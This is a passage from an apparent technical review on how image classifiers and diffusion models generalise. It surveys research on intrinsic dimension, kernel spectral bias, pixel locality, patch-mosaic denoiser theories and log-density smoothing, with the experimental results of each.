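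Learning a whole distribution of images is no easier. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, take ImageNet's intrinsic dimension to be 19. This is optimistic, because the figure comes from a study of networks' internal features rather than of the pictures. If the distribution has two derivatives, the error in estimating it, measured in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), falls as $n^{-2/23}$, so a tenfold improvement takes more than $10^{11}$ times as many samples. From measurements of real image generators, Goyal and Póczos infer that FID falls as about $n^{-0.54}$, so 3.6 times as much data halves it. FID and total variation measure different things, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to that difference.

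Some researchers think the worst-case theory is too pessimistic because its bounds must hold for every smooth distribution, including many that never occur. If plausible distributions form sparse, well-separated clusters, the average error with $n$ training examples can fall as $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ measures how sparse the clusters are. This analysis assumes that the learner knows in advance how plausible each distribution is, and $k$ may be as large as the ambient dimension.

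### Training on images of known dimension

Pope and colleagues tested how dimension affects the number of training pictures a classifier needs. They used BigGAN to make 32×32-pixel pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. They trained a standard convolutional network on larger and larger sets of these pictures, each time until it fitted every training example, and measured its error on 1,700 others. With more free inputs, the network needed more training pictures to reach the same error.

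They then kept all 128 inputs free and resized the pictures to between 16×16 and 256×256 pixels. This raised the ambient dimension from 768 to 196,608 but had little or no effect on the number of pictures needed. The resizing method copies pixels when it enlarges a picture, so the larger versions contained no new detail. The experiment shows that redundant pixels are harmless, as the theorems predict. But a better camera records finer texture, which could raise the intrinsic dimension too.

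For real images, Pope and colleagues drew five random pairs of classes from each of four collections and resized the images to 32×32 pixels. The number of training examples needed to tell two classes apart broadly rose with the estimated dimension, from handwritten digits (about 10) through house numbers (12) and CIFAR-10 (16) to ImageNet (20). But some curves crossed when the training sets were small, and the results for house numbers and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimated dimensions suggested. They concluded that intrinsic dimension matters but is not the only factor.

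Adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures in 256 to 2,560 directions gave largely the same ordering, with noisier sets requiring more examples. But noise also hides part of the picture, so the task would become harder even if dimension had no effect. Pope and colleagues avoided this problem in a test with pictures of letters. They applied up to four kinds of change (scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing), which raised the estimated dimension from 3 to 9, and the number of examples needed again rose on the whole.

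Accuracy depends on the labels as well as the images. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10, but it has 100 classes instead of ten, and the best accuracy that Pope and colleagues list for it is 93.5 per cent, against 99.4 per cent for CIFAR-10.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, found a larger effect of this kind. They trained six networks on four of the usual collections and seven sets of medical scans, using 500 to 1,750 examples from each. Error rose with estimated dimension within each group, but at similar dimension and sample size the networks did much worse on the scans. A small tumour can change the label of a scan while leaving nearly every pixel unchanged. They measured this with label sharpness, which for two classes is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels.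 Label sharpness was about 2.5 times as high for the scans.

Their bound on the error is proportional to the sharpness times $n^{-1/d}$. In 20 dimensions, making up for 2.5 times the sharpness would take $2.5^{20}$, or about 90 million, times as much data. They note that other differences between the two groups could contribute to the gap.

### Manifolds that are hard to learn from

A manifold can have a single dimension and still be practically impossible to learn from. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) constructed such manifolds by running a smooth curve past the corners of a high-dimensional cube. In three dimensions, the curve could pass the corners in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, which changes one coordinate at a time. A cube in $D$ dimensions has $2^D$ corners, so the length of a curve that passes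 most of them grows exponentially with $D$, although the curve never bends sharply.

The task is a parity function, which gives 1 if an odd number of coordinates in an unknown subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is hard to learn when the data lie near the corners of a cube, because a guess that gets the subset slightly wrong does no better than chance. The curve passes near so many corners that the problem stays hard, although a network with one hidden layer can represent the function. Kiani and colleagues proved that methods which learn only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent does, need exponentially many such averages. The result holds for curves whose reach grows more slowly than $\sqrt D$, so this limit on how sharply the manifold bends is not enough to make the function easy to learn.

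Learning is tractable if a manageable number of samples covers the manifold, so that nearly every new point is close to a sample. The output of a network of fixed depth with bounded weights changes only gradually from point to point, so copying the answer from the nearest sample is accurate enough. A limit on the manifold's volume, together with standard regularity conditions, ensures such a cover. A positive lower bound on the Ricci curvature, which limits the manifold's diameter, also ensures one.

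The experiments matched the theory. Training on 1,000 examples from a 10-dimensional sphere gave a low error at every ambient dimension tested. But when the data came from the one-dimensional curve, a network larger than the one that defined the task learned it only if the ambient dimension was small, even with fresh examples at each training step.

"Tractable" here means that the number of samples needed grows as a power of the ambient dimension when the intrinsic dimension is fixed. The number still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

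The result shows that low dimension, even combined with smoothness, does not guarantee that learning is feasible, although nobody has suggested that photographs lie on a curve like this one. Kiani and colleagues think real images fall between their two cases because the dimension differs from place to place. Neither of their proofs applies to such data. With a diffusion model, they estimated 125 to 596 dimensions for different kinds of clothing in a collection of small pictures.

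### Eigenvalues and the alignment of the task

Researchers can calculate the learning curve of kernel regression without referring to a manifold. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. A function called the kernel measures similarity. One example is $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is near 1 when the images $x$ and $x'$ are much closer together than $\sigma$. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression if their weights barely move during training, so researchers often study kernel regression in their place.

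A kernel and a distribution of images determine a list of eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue, much as the covariance of pixels determines a list of gratings. Any task is a weighted sum of these eigenfunctions. With $n$ examples, kernel regression learns roughly the parts of the task that belong to the $n$ largest eigenvalues, as Favero explains. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) call this preference spectral bias and prove that, for the same kernel and images, a task with more of its weight on the leading eigenfunctions has a lower relative error at every sample size. A task with all its weight on the first few eigenfunctions therefore takes few examples to learn, even if the images fill every dimension.

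Low dimension can still play a part, since the eigenvalues depend on the distribution of the images. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) noted that if the ambient dimension were the relevant one, large learning exponents would seem to require tasks that are hundreds or thousands of times differentiable. They measured how the distance between neighbouring images shrinks as a collection grows, and found effective dimensions of about 15 for handwritten digits and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these dimensions, the tasks would need at most tens of derivatives, which is still a lot.

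Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, worked out the eigenvalues of common kernels from the covariance of the images. The eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the principal components. A polynomial whose leading term multiplies $\ell$ components together has the eigenvalue

$$\lambda\approx c_\ell\,\gamma_i\gamma_j\cdots,$$

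where the $\gamma$s are the variances of those components and $c_\ell$ depends on the kernel. Suppose that $\gamma_k=1/k$, close to the power law for photographs, and that each extra factor reduces $c_\ell$ tenfold. A function that depends only on the 20th component then has the same eigenvalue as the product of the first two, so kernel regression learns both at about the same sample size. Functions of coarse patterns of light and dark come early, and functions of fine detail come late.

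Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict learning curves on SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a large set of images that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Their predictions closely matched the measured error, both for artificial tasks and for real labels reduced to two classes. Ordinary networks whose weights changed substantially during training also learned polynomials in the predicted order.

The prediction uses only the covariance of the images and the labels' decomposition into polynomials. Noise with the same spectrum as the images would have almost the same predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, so the structure that distinguishes photographs from this noise, including edges and any curved surface the images lie near, hardly affects this part of the calculation. The method works better for complex pictures than for simple ones, whose principal components are further from Gaussian.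 It fails when the kernel is too narrow and, for some kernels, when the participation ratio of the images is small.

The theory relies on a measured decomposition of the labels, so it does not explain why object recognition depends so much on the leading eigenfunctions. It also describes kernels that treat every direction in pixel space alike. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change how well these kernels learn.

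The shuffle would also leave every distance between images unchanged, so nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension would stay the same. Favero points out that kernels of this type can exploit smoothness and low intrinsic dimension, yet often do much worse than deep networks. Deep networks must therefore use something else, and the obvious candidates are properties that the shuffle would destroy, such as which pixels are neighbours.

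One such property is that a picture of a cat still shows a cat when it is shifted. According to results that Favero reviews, building this property into a kernel helps at most about as much as multiplying the number of training examples by the number of possible shifts. A 32×32 picture with wrap-around edges has 1,024 possible shifts. In 43 dimensions, with $s=2$, 1,024 times as many examples would reduce the error by a factor of only 1.8. Favero found a larger benefit from locality. Very wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality when the task depends on small regions of the picture, because the rate at which error falls with more examples then depends on the size of those regions.

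### Local dependence between pixels

Locality can also make the distribution of images easier to learn, without any manifold. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, assume that distant pixels are independent once the pixels between them are known. To describe this, they link each pixel to those nearby, and call a group of pixels a clique if every pair in it has a link. If the density is positive everywhere, a classical theorem by Hammersley and Clifford splits it into factors,

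$$p(x)=\prod_C \psi_C(x_C),$$

one for each largest possible clique $C$. In a row of pixels where each has links only to its two neighbours, every factor has two inputs, however long the row is.

A learner can then estimate many functions of a few pixels each instead of one function of all the pixels. If the largest clique has $r$ pixels and the slope of the density is bounded, the error of a suitable neural network trained on $n$ examples falls as $n^{-1/(4+r)}$, where the error is the total absolute difference between the estimated and true densities. The best possible rate is about $n^{-1/(2+r)}$, but the only method Vandermeulen and colleagues have for reaching it is too slow to run. Without the assumption that the density factors over cliques, the best rate for $D$ pixels is $n^{-1/(2+D)}$.

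For greyscale CIFAR-10 images, they propose linking each pixel to every other pixel within two steps, including diagonal steps. The largest clique is then a 3×3 block, so $r=9$ instead of 1,024. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the error at the best possible rate.

| Dimension in the rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 9 (largest clique) | 2,048 times |
| 43 (for comparison) | 35 trillion times |
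| 1,024 (all pixels) | 10³⁰⁹ times |

For the neural network, the factor at $r=9$ is 8,192. Vandermeulen and colleagues state a faster rate for this case, $n^{-1/9}$, but their theorem gives $n^{-1/13}$. The rate does not depend on image size, but the constant in front of it can, because a larger image has more factors to estimate.

Under these assumptions the density is positive everywhere, so images fill all the dimensions of pixel space. In the extreme case, where all pixels are independent, the distribution has as many dimensions as there are pixels, yet each pixel's distribution can be learned separately. Vandermeulen and colleagues see their account as complementing the manifold hypothesis, which they think describes the strong dependence among nearby pixels.

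The evidence given for the assumption is a set of scatter plots of pixel values from 100 CIFAR-10 images. Two pixels a few columns apart are clearly correlated, but they look almost independent among images in which a pixel next to one of them has a mid-range value. These plots are a weak test because they compare two pixels at a time and can miss dependence among three or more.

The choice of neighbourhood also matters greatly. Vandermeulen and colleagues cut a 102×102 region out of a photograph of a cat and observed that a border one pixel wide gives little idea of what is missing, while a border 12 pixels wide shows that it is the cat's face. For photographs like this one, they suggest linking pixels up to six steps apart. The largest clique then has 49 pixels, and halving the error requires about two quadrillion times as much data, more than for the 43 dimensions in the table.

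## How image generators generalise

Diffusion models can learn to generate new faces from about 100,000 photographs, far fewer than expected from these rates. It is surprising that the faces are new, because a diffusion model that fitted its training images perfectly would only reproduce them.

### Why a perfect fit copies

For a finite set of training images $x_i$, the best denoiser has an exact formula. Given a noisy image $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, it returns a weighted average of the training images:

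$$\hat x(y)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma=0.1$ and the two closest training images lie at squared distances of 64.0 and 64.2. The closer one then gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of the other. As Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, each denoising step moves the picture towards the closest training image, which raises that image's weight further, until the picture is a copy of it.

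Trained networks therefore produce new images only because they do not reach the minimum of their training objective. Their inductive bias, the restrictions that a network's design and training place on what it learns, must keep them from reaching it. This does not explain why the new images still look like photographs.

### Two networks, two sets of faces

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on 80×80-pixel celebrity portraits. They trained the two networks in each pair on separate sets of equal size, ranging from 1 to 100,000 images, with near-duplicates removed. Both networks then generated an image from the same starting noise.

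When two networks were each trained on their own set of up to 100 face images, each reproduced pictures from its set. With 1,000 images per set, each generated image resembled a training image but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either set, and each denoised unseen faces as well as its training faces.

The number of training images needed for agreement depends on the pictures and the network. A smaller convolutional network with 700,000 parameters reached similar agreement with 20,000 bedroom photographs of 32×32 pixels. Larger face images needed more examples, but the increase was much smaller from 80×80 to 160×160 pixels than from 40×40 to 80×80. From some starting noise, however, the two face networks diverge about halfway through generation and end at different faces.

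The networks' agreement shows that the result no longer depends on which photographs they were trained on, but they could still share a bias, as could Guth and colleagues' networks. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore examined what the networks do to an image, then tested them on artificial pictures for which the best denoiser is at least partly known.

### The directions a denoiser keeps

Their networks add no constants at any layer, so near a given noisy image $y$ each network acts as a matrix multiplying $y$. This matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. It is approximately symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, and

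$$\hat x(y)=\lambda_1\,(e_1\cdot y)\,e_1+\lambda_2\,(e_2\cdot y)\,e_2+\cdots,$$

where $e_k\cdot y$ is the strength of the pattern $e_k$ in the noisy image.

The network splits the noisy image into the patterns $e_k$, keeps those with $\lambda_k$ near 1 and removes those with $\lambda_k$ near 0. For the best denoiser, the sum of the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, averaged over noisy images, is the effective dimension that Guth and colleagues later measured.

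A trained image denoiser uses patterns that change with the picture, whereas a denoiser designed for Gaussian data would use the same gratings for every picture. For a noisy face, the patterns are waves that run along the face's contours and fill its smooth regions, and the finer waves have smaller eigenvalues. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

Such patterns are close to the best choice for pictures in which smooth outlines separate smooth regions. For pictures of this kind with smoothness $\alpha$, the lowest possible squared error falls in proportion to $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ as the noise level $\sigma$ decreases. Networks trained on 100,000 such pictures closely matched this rate for every $\alpha$ tested. Dividing the error by $\sigma^2$ gives an effective dimension that grows in proportion to $\sigma^{-2/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha=4$,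 it rises about 2.5 times for each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$. It never levels off, because an outline can vary in infinitely many ways, so this class of pictures has no fixed dimension.

### Pictures that do lie on a manifold

If the networks were biased towards low dimension itself, they should do at least as well on pictures from a low-dimensional manifold. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 pictures of a disk that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. At low noise, the best possible denoiser keeps only the five directions in which the pictures vary, leaving a squared error of $5\sigma^2$.

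The network's five strongest patterns closely matched those directions, but it also kept others along which the pictures never vary, namely waves along the disk's outline and across the background. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise weakened, so the error fell more slowly than it should have. Results were similar for two simpler collections, a single face at varying brightness, which needs one direction, and a single grating of varying phase and strength, which needs two.

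Training put little emphasis on very weak noise, which may explain part of the shortfall. The researchers give this as the reason the single-face results flatten at the lowest noise levels. But this training emphasis would not explain why the unneeded patterns are again waves that follow contours.

Another control applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to all 100,000 faces. This preserves the intrinsic dimension, the covariance eigenvalues and the entropy. A perfect denoiser would do as well on the shuffled faces as on the originals, because it could put the pixels back, remove the noise and rearrange them again. The network did much worse on the shuffled faces. With the pixels put back in order, its patterns still followed the face, but they were noisier and less well aligned.

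The shuffled faces have the same dimension as the original faces, so low dimension cannot be the reason the originals were easy to learn. The networks are biased towards waves that follow contours, and such waves happen to suit photographs.

### New images as patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli tried to predict the new images that generators produce. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited window of input pixels and applies the same calculation at every position. They derived the best denoiser under each of these restrictions.

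A model that applies the same calculation everywhere, without a limited window, produces only shifted copies of training images. Limiting the window has a larger effect because it gives each pixel its own weights $w_i$, which depend only on how well the window around that pixel matches the same window in each training image. Distant parts of a picture can therefore match different training images. With both restrictions, they can also match patches from different positions. In the finished picture, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings, so the picture is a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

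In the simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the window is 3×3 pixels. A picture is a consistent mosaic if every pixel has the majority colour of the 3×3 block around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, so the two training images give about 4.9 million stripe patterns on a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around.

Kamb and Ganguli compared this theory with real networks. They first measured the networks' windows, which shrink to less than about five pixels late in generation, and then gave the theory's formula and the network the same starting noise. For small convolutional networks and four collections of simple pictures, the median $r^2$, the share of variance in the network's output that the theory predicts, was between 0.89 and 0.96. The theory also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which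 arise because parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart form independently.

The theory matched a U-Net with self-attention, a type of layer that links distant parts of an image, less closely. On CIFAR-10 the theory's median $r^2$ was 0.77, against 0.48 for the copying denoiser. The network often produced a recognisable object where the theory predicted an incoherent mosaic. Local windows therefore explain the novelty of the pictures better than the coherence of the objects in them.

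*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to generators that use a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A 32×32 grid of two-valued tokens has $2^{1024}$ possible states, while a 3×3 window has only 512, so a training set can cover every possible window but not every possible grid.

### How much data a window needs

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, calculated when a window is small enough to prevent copying. Identifying one of 100,000 training images takes about 17 bits. A whole photograph with light noise supplies far more, so the weights concentrate on one image. If the window is small or very noisy, it supplies less, and the weights stay spread over many images. They proved, for large training sets and under mild assumptions, that the switch between these two cases occurs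 where the information in the window equals the logarithm of the number of training images.

At high noise, each pixel supplies information in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so a window $L$ pixels wide supplies about $L^2/\sigma^2$. For a training set of size $N$, the widest window that avoids copying therefore grows as $\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$. To denoise well, the window must also span the waves whose power is about equal to that of the noise. If power falls with spatial frequency $f$ as $1/f^2$, their wavelength is also proportional to $\sigma$. Because both widths grow in proportion to $\sigma$, a training set that is large enough at one noise level is large enough at all of them, whatever the size of the image.

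If power falls as $1/f^{2-\eta}$ instead, $\ln N$ must grow as the image width to the power $\eta$. With Ruderman and Bialek's value of 0.19, doubling the width raises $\ln N$ by 14 per cent, so the number of images required would rise from 100,000 to about 500,000. If $\ln N$ grew in proportion to the number of pixels, doubling the width would require $10^{20}$ images.

This argument relies on scale invariance and does not involve a manifold. It would also hold for spectrum-matched noise, which has higher entropy than photographs and whose widest safe window is no larger. However, it applies to denoisers with windows, which describe large networks only for part of their training. Hunt and colleagues found that the local theory's predictions matched the outputs of transformers and of U-Nets with self-attention at an $r^2$ of around 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, and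 that the agreement then slowly declined.

### Windows that come from the data

Transformers and typical U-Nets can draw on the whole image, yet trained denoisers often compute each output pixel mainly from a window of nearby input pixels. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these windows come from correlations between pixels. The best linear denoiser is the one for Gaussian data, which keeps the principal components that are much stronger than the noise. In natural images these components are roughly gratings, and the coarse ones are the strongest. Under strong noise the denoiser keeps only the coarse gratings, so each output pixel depends on a broad neighbourhood. As the noise weakens, it keeps the fine gratings too, and each output pixel depends mostly on the same pixel in the input.

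They found that a U-Net and a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 depended on their inputs in much the same way as this linear denoiser. For centred portraits, the dependence was not local and followed correlations such as the one between the two eyes. They also trained a new U-Net on CIFAR-10 with a faint letter W, in a random colour, added to every picture. At low noise, its output depended on a W-shaped set of input pixels, so a convolutional network can learn non-local dependence if the data contain it.

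Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced the measured windows in Kamb and Ganguli's theory with windows calculated from pixel covariances. The table gives the average $r^2$ between several predictions and the output of a standard U-Net without self-attention. One row uses patch shapes measured in trained networks, a method from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024). A negative value means the prediction did worse than a constant.

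| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity portraits | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Best linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square windows | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Measured patch shapes | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Windows from pixel covariances | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, trained again | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The square windows are those of Kamb and Ganguli, who got 0.90 instead of 0.30 in their own test on CIFAR-10. Much of this gap probably comes from the network, since their theory was built for small convolutional networks. The linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the images, beats the square windows on all three collections. This is partly because $r^2$ measures the share of variance explained, and most of a photograph's variance lies in its coarse gratings, so a prediction can score well while getting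 the sharp edges wrong.

Even the best prediction is far below the last row for CIFAR-10 and the digits. One likely reason is that it assumes the same dependence between pixels for every picture, whereas the waves that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found follow the contours of each picture. The shuffled faces are also hard to explain from the data alone, because rearranging the pixels would not affect the best linear denoiser but greatly harmed the U-Net.

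Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained U-Nets of different designs on the same 1,000 portraits. The standard version, with three downsampling steps, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four steps, which widen the window, the network mostly copied training images, and with two it produced highly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, and changing how the network treats the image border led it to place facial features without regard to where they belong. These last two versions had the same window as the standard one, so window size alone does not determine the outcome. A network's design probably matters more with 1,000 training examples than with 50,000.

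A layer of $h$ numbers inside a network limits its pictures to at most $h$ dimensions, as BigGAN's free inputs did. A generator's output can therefore be low-dimensional because of the network, which would not be evidence that photographs are low-dimensional.

### Smoothing the log density

Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the manifold a larger role. They assume that training smooths the function a network learns. A diffusion model learns the slope of the log density, so the smoothing acts on the log density rather than the density itself.

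Suppose the training images lie close to a flat sheet, and the density at distance $r$ from it is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2v}$, with a thickness $\sqrt v$ of 0.01. Smoothing the density with a Gaussian of width 0.1 would make the sheet about ten times as thick. Smoothing the log density replaces it with its average over random displacements $\xi$:

$$\mathbb E\!\left[-\frac{(r+\xi)^2}{2v}\right]=-\frac{r^2}{2v}-\frac{\mathbb E[\xi^2]}{2v}.$$

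The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect the slope, and the sheet stays as thin as before. The smoothing still fills the gaps between training images along the sheet, so the generator can produce new images without leaving it.

This is exact for a flat sheet. For a curved sheet, Farghly and colleagues proved that it holds approximately if the smoothing moves points off the surface by less than 1/96 of the surface's reach. Smoothing with the same width $s$ in all directions moves a point off a low-dimensional surface by about $s\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of pixels. For 80×80 grey images, the theorem therefore requires a reach of more than about 7,700 times $s$. The images produced by moving a sharp edge form a strongly curved surface, whose reach is small, so the theorem covers only very slight smoothing of them.

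Their experiments reflect this limit. They first used an autoencoder to convert 100 handwritten 4s into codes of 32 numbers. Smoothing the log density gave new, legible 4s, while smoothing the density quickly spoiled them. They then worked directly with the pixels of 16 pictures of a blurred spot at different points on a circle. Here, smoothing the log density equally in all directions was only slightly better than smoothing the density. The generated pictures stayed close to the true surface when the researchers shaped the smoothing to follow it, but this requires knowing the surface in advance and worked less well for narrower spots.

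In other tests, different smoothing produced different surfaces from the same training points. The surface a generator follows may therefore depend partly on the generator's own bias. Farghly and colleagues did not test ordinary networks. They acknowledge that image manifolds are often highly curved and that diffusion models still learn them from relatively few examples, so other factors, such as network design, must contribute.

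### Manifold, locality or scale

Low dimension does not seem to be the main reason that generators generalise. If it were, rearranging the pixels should have done little harm, and the disks should have been among the easiest pictures to denoise well. Low dimension also would not stop the copying denoiser from copying. To generalise, that denoiser would still need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and photographs appear to have too many dimensions for that to be practical.

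The manifold may still be part of the explanation. The disk network found the five directions along the surface, and smoothing the log density is a plausible way for a generator to fill gaps between nearby images. Both effects could also operate on patches. A window of a few pixels often contains a single edge, which has only a few degrees of freedom, while an image made of many such patches can have thousands. This fits the surfaces that researchers found in 3×3 patches and the high dimensions that Guth and colleagues measured for whole images.

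Locality and scale invariance seem to be the better explanation for why the networks stop copying and why they need so few examples. They predict individual pictures, and they imply that the amount of data needed grows slowly with image size. The origin of the windows is less settled. The W experiment shows that the data can shape them, while the shuffled faces and the altered U-Nets show that the network's design matters too.

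These accounts explain whole objects less well. Agreement with the local theory declines as large networks continue to train, and networks with self-attention produce coherent objects where the theory predicts a mosaic. The tests of predictions for individual outputs also used images of at most 64×64 pixels, much smaller than those current generators produce.
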